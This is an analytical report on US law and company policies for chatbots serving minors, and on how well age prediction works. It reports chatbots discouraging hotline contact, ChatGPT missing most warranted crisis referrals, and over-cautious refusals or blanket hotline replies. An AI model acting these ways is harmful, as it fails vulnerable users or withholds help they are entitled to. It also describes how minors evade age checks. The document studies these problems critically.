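Hawley's text would also fine companies that knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to kill or injure themselves. This rule favors a viewpoint, because it bars a chatbot from urging suicide but not from discouraging it. That probably doesn't invalidate it, even after *Chiles*, because Gorsuch distinguished speech that is bound up with a separate crime, and many states criminalize assisting a suicide. The three verbs also describe pressure on an actual child, so they don't cover fiction. Even Barthold thinks a state might satisfy strict scrutiny with a law against persuading a minor to commit suicide.

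The prediction is less certain for laws with looser wording. Michigan's bill refers to "encouraging" self-harm, and Barthold objects that nobody can say exactly what this covers. Arkansas's law on platforms that promote self-harm has a similar problem.

California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to refer any user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Because this forces the company to say something, courts would normally apply strict scrutiny. Barthold thinks the requirement could still pass, since it serves a compelling interest by narrow means and reaches people when they need help. It also applies to adults, so nobody has to prove their age.

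SB 243 also requires a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. Barthold fears that companies will comply by ending the conversation, which could leave a desperate person worse off. He admits that the statute can also be read to let the chatbot keep talking as long as it does not make things worse. A court that wanted to uphold the law would have good reason to read it that way, because forcing the chatbot to stop talking burdens more speech and may protect the user less.

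Because the law lets people sue over violations, Barthold expects companies to be so cautious that their chatbots give users crisis numbers when they don't need them. Giving an unnecessary number does little harm compared with omitting a needed one, but a chatbot that responds to every sad remark with a hotline may teach teenagers to stop mentioning how they feel.

### Notices and reminders

A requirement that chatbots disclose they are not human is among the easiest to defend. Since a 1985 decision about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court has let governments require factual, uncontroversial disclosures if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and are not unduly burdensome. Thayer thinks AI notices meet this standard. Barthold replies that this easier test applies to commercial transactions, and that a chatbot's conversation is not an advertisement merely because the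 company charges for it. Judges have disagreed on this point.

A single notice at the start of a conversation, as in Hawley's text, would probably survive even if a court applied a stricter test. The rule that a chatbot must not claim to be human when a user asks is safer, because it targets deception. Florida's hourly notice is more doubtful. Barthold calls it "infantilizing overkill" and asks whether children really believe that chatbots are people. To answer him, a state would need evidence that young users forget during long conversations that they are talking to a chatbot.

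Hawley's text would also require every general chatbot to state regularly that it does not provide medical or psychological services. That disclaimer is harder to call uncontroversial when the chatbot has just compared two methods of contraception.

A reminder to take a break is advice, not a factual disclosure like "I am a machine," and Barthold argues that by requiring it, California is making companies express the state's opinion. A court might still accept the requirement because it burdens speech only slightly. A legislature could lower the legal risk by requiring a factual message instead, such as how long the user has been talking.

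Thayer would go further and have companies publish how many minors they detect and how often those minors type words such as "suicide" or "depressed". Such figures are factual, but a company cannot produce them without deciding which users are minors and searching their conversations.

### Flattery and emotional dependence

Michigan's bill would stop chatbots from prioritizing "validation of a user's beliefs" over other aims when they talk to minors. It responds to a reasonable worry that a teenager who hears only agreement may trust the chatbot over people who disagree. But a developer could hardly tell encouragement from excessive validation. The rule may also discriminate by viewpoint, a serious defect under *Chiles*, because it treats agreeing with a user more harshly than disagreeing.

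A state might do better by regulating how companies design chatbots, for instance by forbidding them to train a chatbot to prolong conversations with minors. An official could apply that rule without judging any particular reply, and the "mirror" ruling gives it some support. Barthold would object that training choices are editorial choices. No appellate decision described here has tested such a rule on a chatbot, so it is unclear whether courts would uphold it.

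### Lawsuits instead of statutes

A lawsuit like *Garcia* is another way to hold a company responsible. A jury can consider what one chatbot told one child, and the plaintiff has to prove that it caused the injury. In *Chiles*, Gorsuch distinguished malpractice suits from Colorado's law because requiring proof of injury and causation can leave room for protected speech. A damages claim after a death may therefore be easier to reconcile with the First Amendment than a statute that bans a kind of conversation in advance.

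Such claims are still hard to win. Barthold notes that the law does not usually hold one person liable for another's suicide unless the two had a special relationship, such as a custodian's duty of care. It is unsettled whether a company enters into such a relationship when its chatbot acts as a child's confidant. Claiming a chatbot's reply as its own expression also makes it harder for a company to deny responsibility for what the reply said.

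Florida has sued OpenAI to stop it from offering ChatGPT to minors. The First Amendment limits court orders as well as statutes, and courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid speech before it happens. An order keeping every minor off ChatGPT would be broader than Hawley's ban because it would block access to a general-purpose chatbot, not just companions. If Florida proves that ChatGPT harms minors in specific ways, an order to fix those problems would be much easier to defend.

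### The four requests under American law

It is settled that a state may keep the explicit story from the 15-year-old if the story is obscene for minors, even if chatbot output counts as speech. One can infer from *Paxton* that the state may also make the 35-year-old prove their age, but that case concerned websites with a large share of sexual material. The inference seems fairly safe if users have to prove their age only when they request such a story. It is unsettled how a court would judge a story that the user requests one scene at a time.

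*Brown* protects the violent story for both users if a chatbot's output is speech, but whether courts will treat it as speech is the main uncertainty. If they do, a state would need much better evidence than California had, and it would have to explain why it restricts the chatbot's story but not a novel. Hawley's text avoids this problem because its violence offense covers urging minors to commit real violence, not fiction.

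The contraception answer is not obscene for anyone, so a ban on it would very likely fail if the answer is speech. Under *Chiles*, a law that let chatbots recommend abstinence to minors but not explain contraceptives would also be hard to defend because it would favor one viewpoint, and a state could not save it by calling the explanation medical care. A neutral limit on medical advice is harder to predict. New York's S7263, a bill covering users of all ages, would bar chatbots from giving "substantive" information that amounts to practicing medicine without a license. Kagan's concurrence leaves some room for neutral rules on what doctors and counselors say, but a factual answer about contraception is more like a reference book than a consultation.

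For the message about suicide, courts would probably uphold a duty to give the user a crisis number, though that depends on how they treat compelled speech from a chatbot. A ban on companions could do harm here. The message is an emotional disclosure, so a general-purpose chatbot that responds warmly might become an AI companion under Hawley's definition, which the 15-year-old would be barred from using. A cautious company could avoid this by making the chatbot answer coldly. A rule that requires the crisis number and lets the conversation continue would give a court a less restrictive alternative to the ban.

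## How do AI companies justify and write separate rules for teenagers?

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not take part in first-person violent role-play with anyone under 18, even if nothing graphic happens. A state law requiring the same thing would probably have to pass strict scrutiny under *Brown*. OpenAI does not have to prove to a judge that role-play harms teenagers, or explain why a parental control would not be enough. But it should still give a reason for the rule to a 15-year-old who can't play out a fantasy battle because of it.

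### Judgment and attachment

OpenAI's main reason is that adolescents differ from adults in "risk perception, impulse control, peer influence, and emotional regulation" (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans et al., 2026), a report for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, describes two findings that may help explain these differences. Teenagers seek rewards more eagerly than people of other ages, and social acceptance activates the brain's reward center. The report applies this to social media and games. A chatbot that is always available and usually approves may well appeal to the same tendency, but this is an inference rather than a finding.

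Weak impulse control is a good reason to keep a chatbot from describing a dangerous stunt that a teenager could try the same afternoon, but a poor reason to refuse a question about contraception, since impulsive teenagers need the answer more than cautious ones do.

Emotional reliance is a separate worry, because it can develop whatever the conversation is about. Character.AI, the company that Megan Garcia sued, announced in October 2025 that minors could no longer chat freely with its characters, citing regulators' questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In its review of the app, Common Sense Media warned of attachments that could interfere with human relationships, but acknowledged that a companion can offer what feels like empathy without judgment. A lonely teenager may benefit from that quality and also come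 to depend on it, so a rule against dependence has to distinguish between the two.

Adults become attached to chatbots too. Fazlullah and colleagues mention lawsuits that link chatbots to the suicides of both teenagers and adults, and they argue that companies could adopt safer designs for everyone. If a chatbot should not tell a 17-year-old that it has feelings, it is hard to see why it should tell a lonely 35-year-old that it does. A separate rule for minors makes most sense when adults have a good reason to want what the rule withholds, as with the explicit story in the running example. Otherwise, a company can protect all its users the same way without asking their ages.

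### Parents and lawsuits

Companies also appeal to parents' authority. Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can set hours when it is unavailable, control features such as memory and receive alerts in some emergencies. In *Ginsberg*, New York similarly left the final choice to parents. But parents disagree about what a 15-year-old should read, and most families will probably never change the settings, so the company effectively decides for them through its defaults.

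Legal exposure gives AI companies a more self-interested reason to write separate rules for teenagers. OpenAI launched its teenage version of ChatGPT while facing several lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). Nine months earlier, it had published a blueprint for teen safety laws, which Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) described as an attempt to preempt criticism and shape the norms. The video game industry similarly adopted its ratings under threat of regulation.

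Fear of lawsuits may explain when a company acts, but it does not show that the resulting rule is good for teenagers. A company that mainly wants to avoid blame may prefer ending a conversation about suicide to continuing it well. Still, lawsuits can draw attention to dangers a company has ignored. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that Futurism, a news site, tested Character.AI shortly after Garcia sued. Futurism found many chatbots devoted to suicide on a platform the company called safe for users aged 13 and over. One chatbot discouraged the tester from contacting a suicide hotline.

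### What teenagers may lose

Protecting teenagers often means collecting more information about them. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) argues that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations helps it recognize concerning patterns. That is plausible, but the memory also gives the company a longer record of what a 15-year-old has confided.

Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 showed that such records can be put up for sale. State attorneys general told the court to address privacy and the protection of minors before the company sold its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the 48-page draft contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted.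 The court could still impose them in its order approving a sale, but if it didn't, a teenager's best protection would be to delete the account.

Some teenagers ask a chatbot questions because they have no adult they can ask. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to encourage offline relationships, which is good advice for a teenager with a sympathetic parent, but it helps a gay teenager whose parents disapprove only if ChatGPT also answers the question. Similarly, alerting parents to suicidal thoughts could save a life, but a teenager who expects an alert may stop mentioning those thoughts. OpenAI says it limits what the alerts reveal.

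A few companies' choices also affect a large number of young people. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, cites a 2026 survey in which 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots and 40% of the whole age group mentioned ChatGPT. OpenAI also offers its teen safety policies to outside developers, and it has urged California's governor to sign SB 1119, which would require companies to determine users' ages and submit to independent audits. One company's judgment about teenagers can therefore become other companies' default, and perhaps later law.

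### What the evidence supports

More information is available about how teenagers use chatbots than about how chatbots affect them. O'Leary writes that nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. The article does not explain how OpenAI identified the teenagers or classified their requests, and "information" could include a question about suicide methods. The figure suggests that teenagers would lose a tool they value if OpenAI excluded them, but it does not measure how much they learn. In the Pew survey, far fewer teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support, the use that worries critics most, than for schoolwork.

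There is little evidence of benefit. OpenAI reports "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation of its study tools, but its launch announcement gives no numbers. Common Sense Media says at least two studies suggest that AI companions can ease loneliness, but it warns against accepting this as fact.

The gaps in the evidence of harm depend on its source. Lawsuits describe individual deaths in detail, but they cannot show how common such cases are, and *Garcia* settled without a verdict on what caused Sewell Setzer's death. Tests by journalists and watchdogs are easier to repeat, but they record only what a chatbot wrote to a tester, so they don't show how similar messages affected teenagers.

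Under the standard of proof in *Brown*, this would not justify a ban. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, recommends that lawmakers address "documented harms" without cutting children off from useful tools. A company can fairly act on weaker evidence than a legislature, because it can reverse a bad rule within days and cannot fine or imprison anyone. But it has records of how its users behave, so it has less excuse for remaining unsure.

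### OpenAI's rules for users aged 13 to 17

In December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the principles commit ChatGPT to putting teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and to encouraging support from people offline. ChatGPT should also be clear about what users can expect and treat "teens like teens", neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults. It should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual role-play, drugs, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret.

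OpenAI built on these principles in August 2026 with a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It consists of settings and features within ChatGPT, not a separate app or model. OpenAI applies it to users who say they are between 13 and 17 and to those its age-prediction system classifies as minors.

Some of the changes restrict content. OpenAI reduces minors' exposure to graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges and material that promotes extreme dieting. ChatGPT should also refuse to engage in sexual, romantic or violent role-play with them. Teenagers cannot turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content, but parents with linked accounts can control it.

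Other changes affect how ChatGPT talks to minors. It should avoid talking like a romantic partner, should not lead them to rely on it emotionally, and should not suggest that it is conscious or can feel anything. It reminds them to take breaks. If a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut on homework, it suggests Study Mode, which replaces quick answers with guiding questions. This suggestion reflects a view of how teenagers ought to learn, which many parents and teachers would share, and has little to do with danger.

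Under these rules, the 15-year-old in the running example would not get the explicit story. A violent story would have to be less graphic, and the user could not act out the killer's part. The announced restrictions do not rule out a factual answer about contraception. ChatGPT should respond to the message about suicide by encouraging the user to seek help offline and, if the danger is imminent, to contact emergency or crisis services. OpenAI may also alert a linked parent.

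### How well the teenage version worked

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, just before the launch, then repeated the tests on the same kinds of accounts with the new features switched on, using more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute thought were warranted. It still talked like a friend when users treated it like a person.

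Parental alerts were unreliable. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. This is a serious weakness because a parent who trusts the alerts may assume that nothing is wrong when none arrive.

The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It recommended that minors not use ChatGPT at all, Chatterjee (2026) reported for NPR in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*. The test results are worrying, but they do not fully support that advice, which also depends on what teenagers would use instead and whether it would be safer. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the teenage version from that of other changes OpenAI made in the same weeks. The institute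 receives money from AI companies, including makers of some products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

The results suggest that outright refusals are easier for a company to enforce than changes in how a model responds. ChatGPT can identify a request for explicit role-play from a few words, but it needs the whole conversation to determine whether a sad remark calls for a crisis hotline number.

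### The adult mode that never arrived

Separate rules for teenagers were supposed to give adults more freedom. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Altman defended the decision after a public backlash. OpenAI later wrote that age prediction would let it "treat adults like adults".

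OpenAI delayed the adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported.

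This resembles the Michigan law in *Butler*, which limited adults to what was fit for children. OpenAI would be repeating Michigan's mistake if it held back only because minors might get in, but not if it also doubts that erotic chatbots are good for adults. In both cases, the 35-year-old has to put up with age prediction without getting the adult mode that was meant to come with it.

### Character.AI removes the conversation

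From November 25, 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, whatever the topic. Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. The company expected the change to affect about 10% of its 20 million users.

Minors could still use other parts of the app. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one of them, a guided adventure in which the user picks two or three characters and a genre, then makes choices that steer the plot. The company can control this format more easily than an open-ended conversation, and a character in it is less likely to become a teenager's confidant. But a 15-year-old who is thinking about suicide can no longer tell a character about it, so the restriction prevents helpful replies as well as terrible ones.

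Child safety advocates praised the decision, but it raised doubts about how the company would check ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The policy's future now depends on a new owner, because the company went bankrupt. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blamed the bankruptcy partly on "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". On December 2, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the buyer as committed to the platform's safety standards, but a new owner can usually change a policy that no law requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for legal duties rather than voluntary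 commitments of this kind.

### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Anthropic's consumer terms have required users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. This means the company doesn't have to write a teenage version of Claude, but the age limit excludes a 15-year-old who wants help with algebra as well as one who wants an explicit story. Anthropic has let other companies build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards.

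Google has gone furthest in admitting young users. It opened its chatbot to teenagers in 2023, with filters for subjects such as illegal drugs, and in 2025 it began letting parents give children under 13 access to Gemini through supervised accounts.

In August 2025, Meta said it would train its AI to direct teenagers to expert help instead of discussing self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with them. This policy is more cautious than OpenAI's, and a teenager who wanted to talk may find it cold. That October, Meta said the PG-13 film rating would guide what its AI tells teenagers. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version ready, but let them keep using its assistant.

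### Holding companies to the courts' principles

In *Brown*, the Supreme Court required California to identify an actual problem. OpenAI names the kinds of content it restricts and cites research on adolescent development in general terms, but it does not show that each kind is harmful. Its case is strongest for dangerous challenges and weakest for non-graphic violent role-play. Character.AI pointed only to questions about how open-ended chat "might" affect teenagers. OpenAI has begun publishing tests of how well its models follow its under-18 standards. These tests are useful, but they cannot show whether the standards benefit anyone.

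A court applying strict scrutiny would next ask whether a milder measure would work. OpenAI's rules do fairly well on this test because teenagers can still use most of ChatGPT. The exception is the ban on violent role-play, which covers a sword fight as well as a massacre. Character.AI's rule is much broader. A content filter would not address a worry about attachment, but a permanent time limit might have, and the company used only a temporary one as a step toward its ban. Excluding all minors, as Anthropic has done, is the broadest measure, but a company that doubts it can serve teenagers safely has a defensible reason for it.

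None of these rules distinguishes much between younger and older teenagers. OpenAI applies one set to everyone from 13 to 17, even though the American Psychological Association, which reviewed a draft, encouraged developers to be more protective of younger users. Character.AI also treats a 17-year-old like a 13-year-old. Courts let New York apply one rule to minors of different ages for girlie magazines, but a company can revise its settings far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Companies could reasonably give 17-year-olds more freedom with violent fiction and send fewer alerts to their parents.

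Adults whom OpenAI mistakes for minors can appeal by submitting a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. This protects adults' access but reduces their privacy somewhat. The appeal doesn't help a 17-year-old who thinks ChatGPT wrongly refused a question. A company could let teenagers ask for a review of the refusal itself without involving a parent.

### Where the comparison with the courts fails

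Courts are strict with governments partly because people cannot easily escape a law. A private rule is easier to defend because a teenager who dislikes one chatbot can try another. This argument weakens as the large companies adopt similar rules, and the remaining alternative may be an app with weaker safeguards.

The cases also concern what the government may withhold, whereas a chatbot company has to decide what to write. The First Amendment often requires a state to stay neutral between opinions, but a company cannot stay neutral between encouraging and discouraging suicide. Case law about books and broadcasts offers little guidance on what ChatGPT should have written to the teenager when it failed to mention a crisis service.

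The courts' view of parents does not transfer well to chatbots either. In *Ginsberg*, a parent could buy the magazine for a child, but the shopkeeper did not tell parents what their child had asked for. A chatbot company can do something close to that. Scalia and Thomas disagreed about whether speakers may bypass parents, but their disagreement does not settle how much a company should tell parents about what their child says in confidence.

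## How well can a system tell minors from adults?

OpenAI's rules for teenagers protect only users whom ChatGPT treats as teenagers, and a 15-year-old who wants an explicit story has a reason to enter a false birthdate. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans.

### From signals to a setting

The system starts by collecting signals. OpenAI lists the account's age, the hours when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. No single signal proves much, since somebody who asks about algebra at 4 p.m. on weekdays could be a 15-year-old, a tutor or a parent.

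A model then combines the signals into a score, which one can think of as the estimated probability that the user is under 18. If the score passes a threshold, the account gets the teenage settings. OpenAI's announcement gives no threshold or error rates.

OpenAI says it defaults to "a safer experience" when it lacks confidence or information about a user's age, so adults it is unsure about get the stricter settings. Its age prediction can override the birthdate a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. If an account moves from adult to teenage settings, even after months, the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

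When an adult appeals, the identity-checking company Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. It deletes them within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

### What a 95% accurate system gets wrong

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a system tells minors from adults. As an invented example, suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users, 8 million of them minors, and that its system correctly classifies 95% of each group. The system correctly flags 7.6 million minors and misses 400,000. It also wrongly flags 4.6 million adults, about 38% of everyone it flags. That share is high because adults outnumber minors by more than eleven to one in this example.

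The company could lower the threshold so that the system catches 99% of minors but clears only 85% of adults.

| | Catches 95% of minors, clears 95% of adults | Catches 99% of minors, clears 85% of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged | 7.6 million | 7.92 million |
| Minors missed (false adults) | 400,000 | 80,000 |
| Adults flagged (false minors) | 4.6 million | 13.8 million |
| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 38% | 64% |

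The lower threshold catches 320,000 more minors and restricts 9.2 million more adults, or about 29 adults for each additional minor.

The same calculation works for any service. Let *N* be the number of users, *m* the share who are minors, *s* the share of minors the system catches and *c* the share of adults it clears. Then:

- false adults = *N* × *m* × (1 − *s*)
- false minors = *N* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *c*)
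- adults as a share of everyone flagged = (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*) ÷ [*m* × *s* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*)]

The share of users who are minors matters as much as the system's accuracy. On a homework site where half the users are minors, a system that is right 95% of the time for both groups would classify only one adult as a minor for every 19 minors it correctly identifies.

### Where to put the threshold

A company has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If treating a minor as an adult does harm *A*, and treating an adult as a minor does harm *M*, then restricting a user with score *q* does less harm on average when *q* × *A* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *M*. This is true when *q* is greater than *M* ÷ (*A* + *M*).

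The right threshold differs among the four requests in the running example. If giving the explicit story to a minor is four times as bad as withholding it from an adult, the company should withhold it from anyone with a score above 20%. A careful reply to the message about suicide does almost no harm to an adult, so the threshold should be close to zero and the company may as well give that reply to everybody. No score would justify refusing to answer the contraception question, because the answer doesn't harm minors.

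OpenAI assigns each account to one age category, which cannot reflect these differences. A company could keep the score and apply a separate threshold to each kind of request, but users would find it harder to predict what the chatbot will answer.

### OpenAI's reported errors

The best-known error rate for OpenAI's system comes from a leak. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would mean about 12 million of them were classified as adults. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

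The 12% figure measures errors only for minors. Without the error rate for adults, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was weak or OpenAI had chosen a threshold that misclassified fewer adults. Some adults were given the teenage settings, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported during the global rollout, but we can't tell from complaints how common the mistake was.

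The Youth AI Safety Institute found a more basic failure in autumn 2026, when its testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teenage settings, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Adult testers may not use an account the way a real 13-year-old does, so these tests cannot be used to estimate an error rate. But a plain statement of age is about the strongest evidence a conversation can contain, and a system that uses only general topics and hours of use could easily miss it.

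### Guessing age from a face

When a user appeals by selfie, software guesses their age from their face instead of their behavior. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software. Its first report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), covered six algorithms that developers had submitted voluntarily.

One of the tests imitates Challenge 25, a practice in British shops of asking customers who look younger than 25 for identification. The first algorithms let underage customers through unchallenged at rates between 4.7% and 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST*. In a later round, the lowest rate was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

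The seven-year margin helps keep these rates low, since a 17-year-old has to look 25 to get through. But adults aged 18 to 24 who look their age have to prove their age another way. A company that lowered the threshold to 18 would spare most of them that extra step but let in more 17-year-olds.

Narrow age bands are harder still. In October 2024 the leading algorithm for children aged 13 to 16, from the British company Yoti, had an average error of 1.88 years. It recognized 57% of them as being in that age group and wrongly accepted 8.3% of those aged 8 to 12, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Ambrose cites a much higher recognition rate for Yoti's software, 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds. That rate means little without the rate for adults, because a system that classified everybody as a minor would score 100%.

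*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) also found that a face model overestimated the ages of younger people and underestimated those of older people, with the switch occurring between 30 and 40. Near 18, this kind of bias misclassifies minors as adults more often than adults as minors, unless the company sets the cutoff above 18. On one set of photographs, the model's estimates were also closer to people's apparent ages than to their real ages, so a 17-year-old who looks 22 has a good chance of passing as an adult.

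Age checks make more errors for some groups than for others. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* cites research in which certain face models were less accurate for women and for people of color, who might then have to supply further proof more often. Biometric Update reports that differences between demographic groups have been shrinking among the newest algorithms in NIST's tests. These differences may also depend on which body part is used. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026), which studied age checks using photographs of the back of the hand, found no significant difference among light, medium and dark skin.

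The hand study also shows that a strict threshold can reject many adults. At the recommended setting, only 6% of 16- and 17-year-olds passed as adults, but only 48% of adults passed. Averaging four photographs cut the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds to zero but did not change the rate for adults, so more than half of them would still have needed another way to prove their age.

### Guessing age from what people write

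A chatbot's users write to it at length, which gives it evidence of their age that a shop lacks. A language model can look for clues in that writing. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, used a model to pick out Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. The researchers told the model to treat a stated age, a mention of high school or a parent's control over the writer as strong clues, and homework, exams and prom as weaker ones. Slang or a dramatic tone was never enough on its own.

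*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system built around a Google language model. The system must quote the words that support its conclusion and check that they describe the user rather than, say, the user's child. The researchers tested it on 1,665 synthetic conversations in Chinese in which nobody stated their age directly. It found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the users it flagged were minors. Fifty adult readers averaged 73% accuracy on a harder set of 40 conversations.

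The 94% looks less impressive in a realistic population. Half the test conversations came from minors, and the results imply that the system flagged about 6% of the adults. If only 8% of users were minors, as in the worked example, and the error rates stayed the same, about 44% of flagged users would be adults. The real figure could be lower, because the researchers deliberately chose adults who sounded like teenagers, such as university students. It could also be higher, because real conversations are messier than synthetic ones.

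Writing style can mislead a model about a writer's age. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six language models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked which person had written which. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 matched it correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the adults 90% of the time. When the models estimated the writer's age without a list of choices, even the best was right only a third of the time.

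Lee chose texts that don't fit the stereotype, and three answers cannot establish a general error rate. But the mistake would matter in practice, because a system could take a bookish 15-year-old for an adult or an adult who jokes about hockey for a minor. Lee also found that for five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. A company that used such confidence as its score would have no sound basis for choosing a threshold.

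OpenAI uses another method, which combines hours, topics and account history, but there is little public evidence on how well such signals work. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* rates the reliability of behavioral inference as low. It cites Australia's age assurance trial as evidence that behavior often cannot distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. The trial also considered combining a platform's own data with outside records, such as electoral enrollment or school year. That might improve accuracy, but the company would learn much more about everybody.

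### Children who talk instead of typing

Young children often speak to chatbots, and voices carry clues about age that transcripts lose. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of American children under 13 to language models that accept audio. The models judged the child to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers, depending on the model and the recording. When two of the models read transcripts of the same speech instead, each judged more than half of the children, aged 8 to 11, to be over 13.

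A service that lets users retry an age check until they pass will have a much higher error rate than it advertises. In a test with 28 children and various background noises, one model got 6.1% of its answers wrong. But it answered 27 times for each child, and 68% of the children passed as over 13 at least once.

The default for uncertain cases can matter more than the model, so two companies using the same model could report very different results. One model often refused to answer, and its error rate for short recordings was 14.7% if refusals were counted as "child" but 80.1% if they were counted as "adult". OpenAI says it treats users as minors when it is unsure, while the system that Zhang and colleagues built classifies a user as an adult if the evidence is insufficient.

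Stewart and colleagues also found that a software library had garbled the recordings for one model. The model still gave confident answers, with no sign of the fault, and estimated an average age of 37 for children whose average age was 7. The researchers conclude that a company should test the whole system its users encounter, not the model alone.

### How minors get around it

A minor who knows that the system infers age from behavior over time can open a new account whenever the system classifies them as a minor. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* warns that age inference may encourage short-lived accounts for this reason. OpenAI could treat every new account as a minor's until it had enough evidence of the user's age, but then it would initially misclassify every new adult user.

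Age inference is more likely than a single check to detect a minor using an adult's account, because it continues to analyze behavior, which may change when someone else uses the account. OpenAI loses this advantage once a user verifies their age, because it stops predicting the age of that account. A 15-year-old using a parent's verified account would have adult settings for as long as the parent allowed it or didn't notice.

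Teenagers have also fooled face checks with photographs of older people and AI-generated faces. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says OpenAI's advisers expected minors to get around the company's protections whatever it did. They were probably right about determined 17-year-olds. A check that stops most 12-year-olds is still useful, particularly if the company doesn't promise parents more than that.

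### Everyone gets an age score

To find 8 million minors among 100 million users, a company also has to analyze the habits and topics of the 92 million adults, including those it classifies correctly. The company may already hold this information, but *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* points out that age inference gives it a reason to collect more and keep it longer. Services that work without an account would also have a reason to start requiring one.

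Many people dislike having their age guessed from their online activity. In a 2024 Australian survey described in the same review, about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that did this, compared with about 38% for a face scan or voice print and two-thirds for showing an official identity card. Tracking takes the least effort from users, yet it was among the least popular methods. The survey was about online activity in general. People might object less to a chatbot guessing their age, since it reads their messages anyway, or they might object more, because they tell chatbots things they would never post.

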